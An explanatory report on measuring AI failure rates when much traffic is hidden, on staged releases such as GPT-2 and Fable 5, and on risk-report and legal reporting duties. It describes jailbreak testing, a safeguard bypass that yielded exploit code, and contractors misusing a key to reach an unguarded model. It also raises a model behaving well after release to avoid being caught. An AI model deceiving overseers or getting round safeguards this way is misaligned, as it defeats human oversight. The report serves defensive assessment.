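| Hidden share | Overall limit with no assumption | Overall limit if hidden traffic is at most 10 times worse | Largest multiple that meets a tolerance of 0.01 per cent |
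|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.006 per cent | 24 |
| 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 0.011 per cent | 8.8 |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.019 per cent | 4.9 |

The multiple can mislead, because 0.003 per cent is an upper limit on the visible failure rate, not a measured rate. If the true visible rate were 0.0001 per cent, the rate in hidden traffic could be more than 200 times higher without exceeding the tolerance. The highest acceptable failure rate in hidden traffic is a clearer figure. It is about 0.026 per cent, or one failure in 3,800 conversations.

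A larger visible sample would do little to raise the highest acceptable failure rate in hidden traffic. If the developer found no failures in a million visible conversations, that rate would rise only to about one in 3,100 conversations, even though the largest acceptable multiple would rise from 8.8 to 109. Reducing the hidden share from 30 to 10 per cent instead would raise the rate to about one in 1,400.

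There is little evidence about which multiples are realistic. In one of the few relevant measurements, Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat forecasts were mostly within a factor of 11 of the real ChatGPT rate, but they were much less accurate for agents' work. WildChat's age probably added to the error, and ordinary ChatGPT use differs from hidden traffic. Still, the results give an assessor some reason not to treat a factor of ten as cautious.

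### Reweighting when the true mix is known

An assessor who knows what people use the model for on every route can do better than guess a multiple. Suppose visible traffic is 80 per cent chat and 20 per cent coding. The fault this time is a more common one, falsely claiming to have checked an answer, which happens 2 times per 100,000 conversations in chat and 10 times in coding. The visible rate is

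0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per 100,000

If billing records or customer surveys show that the true mix is half chat and half coding, the assessor keeps the two failure rates and changes the shares:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 per 100,000

An assessor can use the hidden share of conversations to check a claimed mix of uses. If 20 per cent of visible conversations are about coding and 30 per cent of all conversations are hidden, coding can make up at most 44 per cent of the total, and only if every hidden conversation is about coding. For coding to reach half of the total, at least 37.5 per cent of conversations must be hidden. An assessor who is told that 30 per cent of use is hidden and half of all use is coding should therefore question one of the figures.

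Reweighting assumes that the model fails as often in hidden coding as in visible coding. Manski calls this assuming that outcomes are missing at random within each group, and points out that the available data can never refute it. The assumption could easily be wrong here, because visible coding might consist mostly of hobbyists' scripts while hidden coding includes agents that maintain a bank's payment system.

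The assessor can make the assumption more believable by dividing use into smaller groups, for example by separating agents that can change files from those that can only read them. But each group then has fewer visible examples. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of all use but has only 300 visible conversations, none with a failure. The upper limit on that group's failure rate is 1 per cent, so the group could add up to 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate, which is 20 times the tolerance in the earlier example.

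The method fails completely for a kind of use with no visible examples. Suppose 5 per cent of all use comes from software that places orders with hospital pharmacies, and the rest is split evenly between chat and coding. Chat and coding together contribute 5.7 failures per 100,000 conversations. Nobody knows the pharmacy software's failure rate, which could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 5.7 to about 5,006 per 100,000.

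An analyst might leave out the pharmacy software and rescale the other shares to add up to 100 per cent. This gives 6 per 100,000 again, but the result depends on an unstated assumption that the pharmacy software fails exactly as often as the average of chat and coding.

### Why hidden traffic differs from visible traffic

Many of the reasons people and companies end up on hidden routes are connected with how the model might fail. The assessor therefore can't assume that *u* equals *v*, as would be true if traffic became hidden at random.

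Some users, such as attackers and companies copying a model, hide because of what they do. Others, such as law firms and hospitals, do confidential work. A third group isn't trying to hide, such as companies that may use Amazon Bedrock simply because they already buy computing from Amazon.

Hidden traffic can have a higher rate of one fault than visible traffic and a lower rate of another. Hospitals ask more questions about doses than most users, so answers that give dangerous doses may be more common in hidden traffic, even if hospital staff ask more carefully. Hospitals are unlikely to ask for help with attack software, so their conversations would lower the rate of that fault. An assessor should therefore set a separate limit for each fault on how many times more common it could be in hidden traffic, instead of using one multiple for the whole model.

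It also helps to split the hidden share by route. Suppose the 30 per cent consists of 20 per cent on cloud platforms, 9 per cent under contracts that bar sampling, and 1 per cent through relays. For dangerous doses, the assessor might accept that these groups are at most 2, 5 and 100 times worse than the visible limit. The overall limit is then

0.003 × (0.7 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 100) ≈ 0.008 per cent

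This meets the tolerance of 0.01 per cent, although the relays contribute more to the total than all the visible traffic does. If the assessor could not set a limit for the relays, the overall limit would be just over 1 per cent. Any group that makes up more than 0.01 per cent of use would push the overall limit above the tolerance if the assessor could not set a limit for that group.

### Estimating the hidden share and its failure rate

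A developer can start estimating *h* from billing records, but these usually measure tokens or money, and *h* must be a share of conversations because *v* is a failure rate per conversation. Suppose hidden customers account for 60 per cent of billed tokens. If their conversations use 3.5 times as many tokens on average as visible ones, they account for only 30 per cent of conversations. The developer may have to ask a cloud platform for the average length of hidden conversations.

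Billing records also leave out downloaded copies and count a relay's traffic as ordinary use. For a model that anyone can download, there may be no credible upper limit on *h*. If the estimate is uncertain but has a credible upper limit, the assessor can use that limit. If *h* could be as high as 40 per cent, the largest acceptable multiple falls from 8.8 to 6.8.

Business customers could volunteer some of their conversations to help estimate *u*, but customers who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that people who volunteer for drug studies may be unusually health-conscious, or may have advanced disease or treatments that have failed. These differences can bias the results in either direction. Similarly, a hospital might volunteer because its pharmacists check every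 answer, or because it has already had trouble with the model. The developer could compare volunteers with other customers on data it has for both, such as how much they use the model, but similar usage would not prove similar failure rates.

An audit avoids this bias if the auditor chooses conversations at random from all hidden traffic, and it need not be large. In the dangerous-dose example, the highest acceptable rate in hidden traffic was about 0.026 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, about 11,400 hidden conversations with no failures would be enough to show that the rate is no higher than that. The assessor would learn far more from these than from another 900,000 visible ones. Because the result combines two separate 95 per cent limits, the assessor can be sure of only 90 per cent confidence in the overall figure, and would need somewhat larger samples to reach 95.

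Refusals weaken an audit quickly. If customers responsible for half the hidden traffic refuse to take part, the auditor has no data on 15 per cent of all conversations. Without any assumption about those conversations, the overall limit is again about 15 per cent, however well the model performs for everyone else. An auditor should therefore report the share of traffic lost to refusals as well as the number of conversations examined.

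Incident reports can show that hidden traffic is worse than expected, but they can rarely show that it is safe. Suppose customers have 10 million hidden conversations in a month and report 4,000 confirmed dangerous doses. The rate in hidden traffic is then at least 0.04 per cent. If hidden traffic makes up 30 per cent of use, the overall rate is at least 0.012 per cent, which is above the tolerance, even if the visible traffic contained no dangerous doses. If customers reported only ten cases, the true number could still be 4,000, because many users would not notice a wrong dose or would not tell the developer.

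An absence of reports is stronger evidence that failures are rare when nearly everyone responds. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99 per cent of residents have answered, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10 per cent have, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence. A developer could ask every business customer to confirm each month whether it had found any failures, so that its records distinguish "none" from "no answer". Even a full set of answers would count only the failures that customers had noticed.

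### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

For some failures, even 0.003 per cent would be far too high. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, introduces a way to forecast failures that do not appear in a test.

A model may give different answers to the same request. It might refuse 999 times to explain how to make chlorine gas and comply once. The researchers call the chance of a bad answer to a particular request its elicitation probability. They can estimate it by asking the model the same question many times, or calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer from the model's word-by-word probabilities. A request can therefore provide information about risk even if the first answer isn't bad.

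The method then extrapolates from the riskiest requests in the test to a larger number of requests. One request in *n* has an elicitation probability above *Q*(*n*). Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) often falls by about the same proportion each time *n* grows by a constant factor. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest requests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest request in 100 produces a bad answer 0.01 per cent of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 0.1 per cent of the time. The value of −ln *Q*, where *Q* is the probability of a bad answer, falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the riskiest request in 100,000 will produce a bad answer about 2 per cent of the time. A developer could forecast this after testing only 1,000 requests.

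To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these and checked the forecasts against larger samples. Across all settings, 72 per cent of forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the true value. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

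These results are useful when developers would otherwise observe nothing, but a tenfold error could easily change whether a model is judged to meet a tolerance. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the chance that the model gives any useful instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly forecast 75 per cent of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

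The forecasts assume that test requests come from the same mix as real requests. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the mixes differ. They suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small trial, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use a new model in new ways.

Hidden traffic affects both the number and the kinds of request. Miscounting the requests changes the forecast little. If the developer in the invented example had counted only the 100,000 visible requests, adding the 43,000 hidden ones would raise the forecast for the riskiest request from about 2.1 to 2.4 per cent. A difference in the kinds of request could matter much more, because the forecast depends entirely on a few extreme cases. If the most dangerous requests come through relays, the ten riskiest visible requests may provide no information about them.

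Later methods measure rare failures more efficiently, but an assessor still has to know how often people make each kind of request to calculate an overall rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given request. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. If a particular harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as one hundredth of an answer from the real model.

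Williams and colleagues suggest a related improvement to deployment simulation. A developer could replay more of the conversations that are likely to cause failures, then correct for having chosen them. The correction requires knowing how common those conversations are in real use, but the developer can count them only in visible traffic.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the problem by defining an artificial mix of prompts. Their method, RARETRAP, turns random numbers into strings of words from a separate model's vocabulary. It tests a batch, keeps the prompts with the most severe results, generates variations on them and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final batch reaches the chosen severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

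The researchers tested 12 models for excessively long answers and ten of those for endless repetition. The estimates varied substantially with the artificial mix they used, so they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common a behaviour is in real use. A rate of one in 5,000 measured on random strings of words cannot replace *u* in the formula for the overall rate.

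Customers with hidden traffic could run the method of Jones and colleagues themselves. A hospital could resample answers to its own requests and send the developer only the number of requests and the ten highest elicitation probabilities, without any text. The developer could then forecast rare failures for that hospital separately. Someone would have to pay for the repeated sampling, and the hospital would need a grader that reliably detects dangerous doses. This approach would not cover relay users, who have no reason to cooperate.

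## Deciding whether to widen a release

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong estimate by using a staged release. The developer gives the model to a few users, watches what happens, and adds more users if the results are acceptable. If a fault appears while 50 companies have the model, the developer can fix it before millions of people depend on the model.

The results of one stage help predict the next only if later users resemble the earlier ones and the developer can see what the earlier ones did. Both conditions are hard to meet, because developers tend to pick early users who are careful or skilled, and many of those users have contracts that prevent the developer from seeing their text. If a stage has no recorded failures, the model may be safe, users may not have tried anything dangerous, or failures may have occurred that the developer could not see.

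### GPT-2

OpenAI made the method well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

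OpenAI published the weights each time, so it received no telemetry. Instead, it searched public forums for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. According to its 2019 report on the release, OpenAI found people discussing misuse on the forums but no evidence there that anyone had carried it out. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers rated the full version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

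These findings were useful evidence of what the model could do, but much weaker evidence of what people did with it, since a spammer working alone had no reason to mention it on a forum. The stages also varied the size of the model without limiting the number of users, because anyone could download each version. By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, which left OpenAI less to gain from waiting.

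### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic staged a release by choosing who could use the model. Its own staff used Claude Mythos Preview first, and on 7 April Anthropic announced access for a group of companies that build or protect important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that access was restricted because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of similar ability to everyone once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous answers.

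| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview becomes available outside Anthropic, including through three cloud platforms |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | New partners must meet security requirements before they get access |
| 9 June | The general public (Fable 5) and existing partners (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 has new classifiers; Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity ones lifted |
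| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Anthropic withdraws both models after a US government order |
| 1 July | The general public (Fable 5) and some US organisations (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 returns with an additional classifier |

The partners were a poor sample of the public. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the 150 new organisations, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to give them a head start in repairing it, and the original partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But a bank's use of the model to find weaknesses in its own code does not show how often strangers would use the model to look for weaknesses in the bank's code.

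Anthropic therefore justified the wider release mainly by its new safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

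The company also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Other outside testers found none on long agent tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic concluded that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". It aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly to find that it could stop an attacker before any large-scale use, though it did not expect to prevent every jailbreak.

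Attackers might spend far more than a thousand hours. Assuming each hour has the same small chance of success, testers could find nothing in 1,000 hours even if the true rate were about one success every 330 hours. At that rate, a hundred attackers each working one 40-hour week would put in 4,000 hours and could succeed up to 12 times. This estimate is rough, because hours of testing are not really independent and professional testers may be better than most attackers. Still, the possibility of successes that testing missed explains why Anthropic also relied on monitoring.

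The timing is harder to defend. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it released Fable 5. Testing had been going on for weeks, so the decisive results may have arrived in between, but Anthropic's launch announcement included no preset limit, such as a jailbreak rate, that would have delayed the release. The 150 new partners are unlikely to have contributed any evidence in seven days.

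Another part of Anthropic's plan was better suited to the problem. In April the company said it would introduce new safeguards with an Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview. This exposes the classifiers to requests from the general public while a failure would do less harm. But attackers have less reason to break the safeguards on a weaker model, so the classifiers may not face a determined attack until the stronger model is released.

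Evidence about a model's intentions also has to still apply from one release to the next. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, argues that if earlier models had pursued harmful goals, their wide use would have produced warning signs. It gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than previous models. It also accepts that a model could in principle behave well for months after a public release to avoid being caught, though it considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. A longer wait between stages would not reveal a model that did this.

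### Three weeks without the model

Fable 5's withdrawal tested whether Anthropic could reverse a stage of a release. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

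Anthropic could evidently withdraw a model quickly, but only by cutting off far more people than the order covered. The company also disputed the need to withdraw the model. In its tests, Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that recalling models for such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

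The company then trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It later narrowed the biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. Changes like these complicate a staged release, because data collected before a change come from a slightly different product. After loosening a classifier, a developer should restart its count of any fault the classifier was meant to prevent.

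### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Vetted access has become permanent for the riskiest abilities. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is available only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, while the public gets Fable 5.2, a counterpart with heavier safeguards.

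Glasswing admitted whole organisations, whereas each OpenAI approval for cybersecurity work covers a single user, project and model. A large bank would find organisation-wide access more convenient, since it would not have to apply again for each new team. But a narrow approval gives the developer a clearer idea of what to expect, so it can treat requests from another project or for another model as a warning sign.

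Governments have also begun to influence who gets access. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic had chosen its first partners itself, but in June it needed the government's approval to restore Mythos 5 to some of them.

Vetting tells a developer who the users are, but not whether they run the model safely. On 31 August Anthropic was still developing safety practices for partners that use Mythos 5, nearly five months after it had announced access to Mythos Preview. By then it had asked outside testers to isolate their test systems, tell the model exactly which targets were allowed, and use monitoring that stops a run when the model goes beyond those targets. Partners using a model without its cybersecurity safeguards would have needed similar rules from the start.

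### How Mythos Preview leaked

A restricted stage also depends on keeping everyone else out. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The Next Web, summarising Anthropic's August risk report, says this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the breach in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Anthropic says nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data.

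Press reports describe a very similar incident. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

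These accounts probably describe the same incident, since both involve a contractor and 7 to 21 April is two weeks. However, The Next Web's summary mentions contractors with a key but no online forum, so it leaves unclear how many people used the model. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the group had avoided cybersecurity work. That would help to explain why no alarm alerted Anthropic to the group, but the group also had an obvious reason to say so.

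If the accounts do match, people outside Anthropic's list of about 50 approved organisations were using Mythos Preview from the first day of its limited release. Anthropic's April risk update left out dangers from outside use because so few customers had access. That was fairly reasonable because the update concerned harm a model might cause on its own initiative, not deliberate misuse. An assessment of misuse could not have relied on the list in the same way.

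The developer could have looked for the leak without reading any conversations. Each key should work only for the models its holder needs, and a request for any other model should fail and alert someone. OpenAI's practice of approving one model at a time follows the same principle. Such a check would have stopped these contractors only if it also covered vendors' systems, which are easy to overlook. The classifiers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms had been off for eleven months for a similar reason.

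### What a stage without failures proves

Even if a developer can see every request in one stage of a release, the results can justify only a limited expansion. Suppose the developer checks one million requests and finds no case of a particular fault, such as an agent deleting files without being asked. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million. If the next stage brings a billion requests from the same kinds of user, there could be about 3,000 unrequested deletions.

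The result depends only on how much larger the next stage is. If *n* checked requests contain no failures and the next stage has *g* times as many, then the upper limit on the expected number of failures is

(3/*n*) × *gn* = 3*g*

A thousandfold expansion could produce up to about 3,000 failures, and a tenfold one up to about 30, which is the best argument for expanding in several steps. If the true rate were 3 per million, a stage of ten million requests would produce about 30 failures. The developer would almost certainly notice the problem before reaching a billion requests, and might stop after the first two or three failures.

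New kinds of user add failures that could not have appeared in the earlier stage. Suppose one request in 1,000 in the wider release comes from people who let an agent act freely on a home computer with no backups, and none of the early users did this. If the model wrongly deletes files in one of every 1,000 such requests, that adds 1,000 failures in a billion requests, even if the first million requests had none.

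Hidden traffic also weakens the evidence. If the developer could check only 600,000 of the million requests, the limit on failures in the next stage would rise from 3,000 to 5,000, and that assumes the failure rate was no higher among the other 400,000.

### A procedure for each stage

A developer should write down the conditions for each stage before it begins, because commercial pressure to expand grows once customers are waiting. The table gives an example for the file-deleting agent, whose developer has decided to tolerate at most one wrongful deletion per 100,000 requests. The waiting times are illustrative, and a developer would have to adjust them to the fault and the number of users.

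| Routes opened | Minimum information | What stops expansion | Shortest wait | Means of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | A full record of every agent job | Any deletion that nobody can explain | 4 weeks | Switch the model off on company systems |
| Vetted organisations on the direct API | Named users, stored content, weekly incident reports | Upper limit above 1 in 100,000, or use by anyone not on the list | 4 weeks | Cancel the organisation's keys |
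| Public apps and the rest of the direct API | Content, accounts and links between requests | Upper limit above 1 in 100,000 | 8 weeks | Send requests to an older model, by route or by topic |
| Cloud platforms and customers with zero data retention | Monthly counts of sessions checked and failures confirmed | A missing report, or a rate above the limit agreed for this group | 12 weeks | A contract that lets the developer have the model disabled |
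| Downloaded weights | None after release | Upper limit too high in tests without safeguards | All waiting comes before release | None |

To show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 checked requests with no failures. With one failure it needs about 474,000 in total, and with two, about 630,000. It should choose one of these sample sizes in advance. If it instead keeps checking after each failure and widens the release as soon as it meets any of the three conditions, it has about a 9 per cent chance, rather than 5 per cent, of approving a model whose true rate is exactly one in 100,000.

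One widely shared jailbreak could matter more than a thousand that nobody can repeat, so a failure rate is the wrong test for whether jailbreaks should stop a release. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first criterion. If a developer and a government had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they might still have disagreed about the score, but they would have known which scores required a withdrawal.

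The wait before widening a release should be longer than it normally takes to discover a failure. A user may not notice that a file was deleted until the end of the month. The leaked key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks before anyone told Anthropic, so a ten-day stage could have ended before Anthropic knew about the leak. Waiting also leaves customers without a useful product, and competitors may release a similar one with fewer safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

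The developer needs to test its ways of withdrawing a model before anyone depends on them. It could switch one small group of customers back to an older model for an hour and check that none of their requests still reach the new one through a cloud platform or a forgotten API key. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 is a milder option because it lets the developer withdraw one ability and leave the rest of the model in use.

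### Whether confidential customers should wait

The table puts customers who need confidentiality near the end. A developer that first releases a model through the routes it can observe well will find common faults sooner and can examine each one in full. In July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 first on its own apps and API, and promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as soon as it could. Anthropic did not say it chose this order because it could observe those routes better.

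Hospitals, law firms and banks can fairly object that this order of release penalises them for protecting other people's confidential information. It could also be dangerous for cybersecurity, since banks may need a strong model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The routes that developers can observe well also carry much of the least vetted use. A developer that opened its consumer app first would give a powerful model to anonymous users before giving it to a bank whose security staff it had met.

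Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Amazon Bedrock and two other cloud platforms months before it released Fable 5 to the public. This makes sense if the main concern is misuse, because knowing who the customers are can partly replace reading what they write. It helps less with faults in the model itself. A trustworthy bank's agent may delete the wrong files as easily as anyone else's, and the developer will not hear of it unless the bank reports it.

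A reasonable compromise is to admit confidential customers early but limit their share of use. Suppose a million visible requests have produced no failures, which puts the upper limit on the visible failure rate at 3 per million. If the developer assumes that the confidential rate is at most 20 times that limit, it can keep the overall rate below 10 per million by holding confidential customers to about 12 per cent of requests. If those customers report their failures reliably, the developer can replace the assumed rate with a measured one and, if it is lower, raise their share.

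### Releasing the weights

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes this kind of release as one-directional, since a developer that starts with a closed model can still open it later. The framework recommends stricter limits before release than for a model that stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can no longer monitor use or stop people from removing the safeguards. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own models, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

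A fault can cause many more failures when the developer cannot withdraw the model. Suppose a model wrongly deletes files once in a million requests, and people send it ten million requests a day. If the developer hosts the model and takes five days to notice the fault and withdraw it, there will be about 50 deletions. If people run downloaded copies for three years at the same rate, there will be about 11,000. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it helps only those who install it.

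There are good arguments for accepting this risk with some models. A hospital can run downloaded weights on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and independent researchers can examine the model far more closely than an API allows. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much computing power that retraining them for misuse is mainly a concern with well-resourced groups. The arguments are strongest for models that could do little harm even if misused.

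A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still gather evidence in stages before doing so. It can offer the model through its own API for several months, or publish a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If classifiers were blocking dangerous requests to the API, the results will make the model look safer than it will be after release, because people who download the weights can run them without classifiers. Before publishing, the developer should therefore retrain a copy to remove its refusals, as an attacker would, and decide whether it could accept that version in general use.

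## Checking a developer's claims about how its model is used

People outside an AI company usually have to judge a release from the company's own risk report. These reports are long (Anthropic's for August 2026 has 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is) and are mostly about the model and its safeguards. A regulator, auditor or customer also needs to know how much of the model's use the report's evidence covers.

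### Questions to put to a risk report

| Question | A usable answer | A reason to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Which routes does the report cover? | A dated list that includes staff, contractors, testers, cloud platforms and downloads | "All our products" |
| What share of use does each route carry? | Percentages, the unit counted, and an upper limit for the hidden share | "Widely used" |
| What did the developer sample? | The number of conversations, the dates, the exclusions and the grader's error rate | "Millions of conversations" |
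| What did it assume about the rest? | A limit for each fault on each hidden route, with reasons | One failure rate for "the model" |
| Who checked these answers? | A named reviewer, what the reviewer saw, and who could cut the review | "Independent experts" |

Anthropic's February report does poorly on the first two questions. The company presented it as an assessment of its activities as a whole but left out the contractors' platforms. It also said it expected the public, major governments and major technology companies to use Claude Opus 4.6 "to a substantial degree", which could mean a hidden share of 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

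According to the contents list of Anthropic's August report, the part on misaligned models has about eight pages arguing that the company would limit harm from internal use, and about one page arguing the same for outside use. A long appendix describes the monitoring of internal use. The shorter argument can still be sound, but a customer should ask what evidence supports it.

A reader also needs to check what a rating refers to. The February report distinguishes between the risk Anthropic's models add to that already posed by other developers' models and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The first could be low simply because other developers' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's four rated risks also leave out people using its models for cyber attacks. It assesses those attacks under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which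 its online transparency hub describes as its way of complying with California law. A bank probably cares most about cyber attacks, and it would miss that assessment if it read only the risk report.

The date matters too. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

An auditor with access to internal records can test the list of routes by adding up the traffic. Suppose a developer's computers produced 100 billion tokens in one week, and its apps, API customers, staff and contractors account for 94 billion. The auditor should ask where the other 6 billion went before reading anything else. This check would not cover Amazon Bedrock, which runs on AWS's computers, so the auditor would need Amazon's invoices as well.

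### What the Transparency Index measures

Readers can compare companies using *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which asks 100 questions about each company's flagship model. Each question comes with a definition, notes on what would count as an answer, and an example of a good answer. A company earns a point for each question it answers adequately. Five questions concern usage data, seven concern who uses the model and for what, and another seven concern monitoring after release.

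The 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Usage and its effects were among the topics they disclosed least about. Part of the fall is probably due to changes in the index, which added new questions and low-scoring companies such as xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

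The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers collected public information with the help of AI agents, and people checked each item. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect the fact that a company didn't submit one.

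The index scores companies on what they make public, so a developer can score high even if it knows very little about how people use its model. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, although it lacks usage information from the firms that deploy its models.

One question covers the split between consumer and business use, but only across the channels "for which the developer has usage data". A developer could answer "70 per cent consumer" and earn the point. If 40 per cent of all its use were outside those channels and came entirely from businesses, the true consumer share would be 42 per cent.

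Two other questions are more useful when their answers are compared. One is what the model's five largest distribution channels are, and the other is which channels the developer has usage data for. Any channel that appears only in the first answer is a large one for which the developer has no usage data. Neither question would have revealed the contractors' platforms, because Anthropic does not distribute its models to customers through them.

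### What the law requires developers to report

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. Article 55 requires these developers to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

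Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release, using sources such as user feedback, public forums and incident databases. They have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Each deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If hospital software that uses the model through a cloud platform gives a patient a fatal dose, the ten-day deadline does not start unless the developer finds out.

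The Act does little to make anyone tell the developer how its model is used. Article 53 instead requires the developer to give information to the companies that build products on its model. Under the Code, signatories should make reporting easy for those companies and their users, but the Code does not bind the companies or users.

The Act's strongest duty to pass information back applies to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Under Article 26, a business that uses such a system must monitor it and tell the system's provider about serious incidents. The provider is usually the company that built the product, so the report may not reach the model's developer. The associate's legal-research product probably falls outside this rule, because the high-risk category covers tools for courts but not for law firms. If she cites an invented case, her firm,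 the wrapper company and AWS appear to have no duty under these articles to tell Anthropic.

US state law has a similar gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. Both laws place the reporting duty on the developer. An engineer at a wrapper company could report an incident to the California office, as any member of the public can, but SB 53 does not require it.

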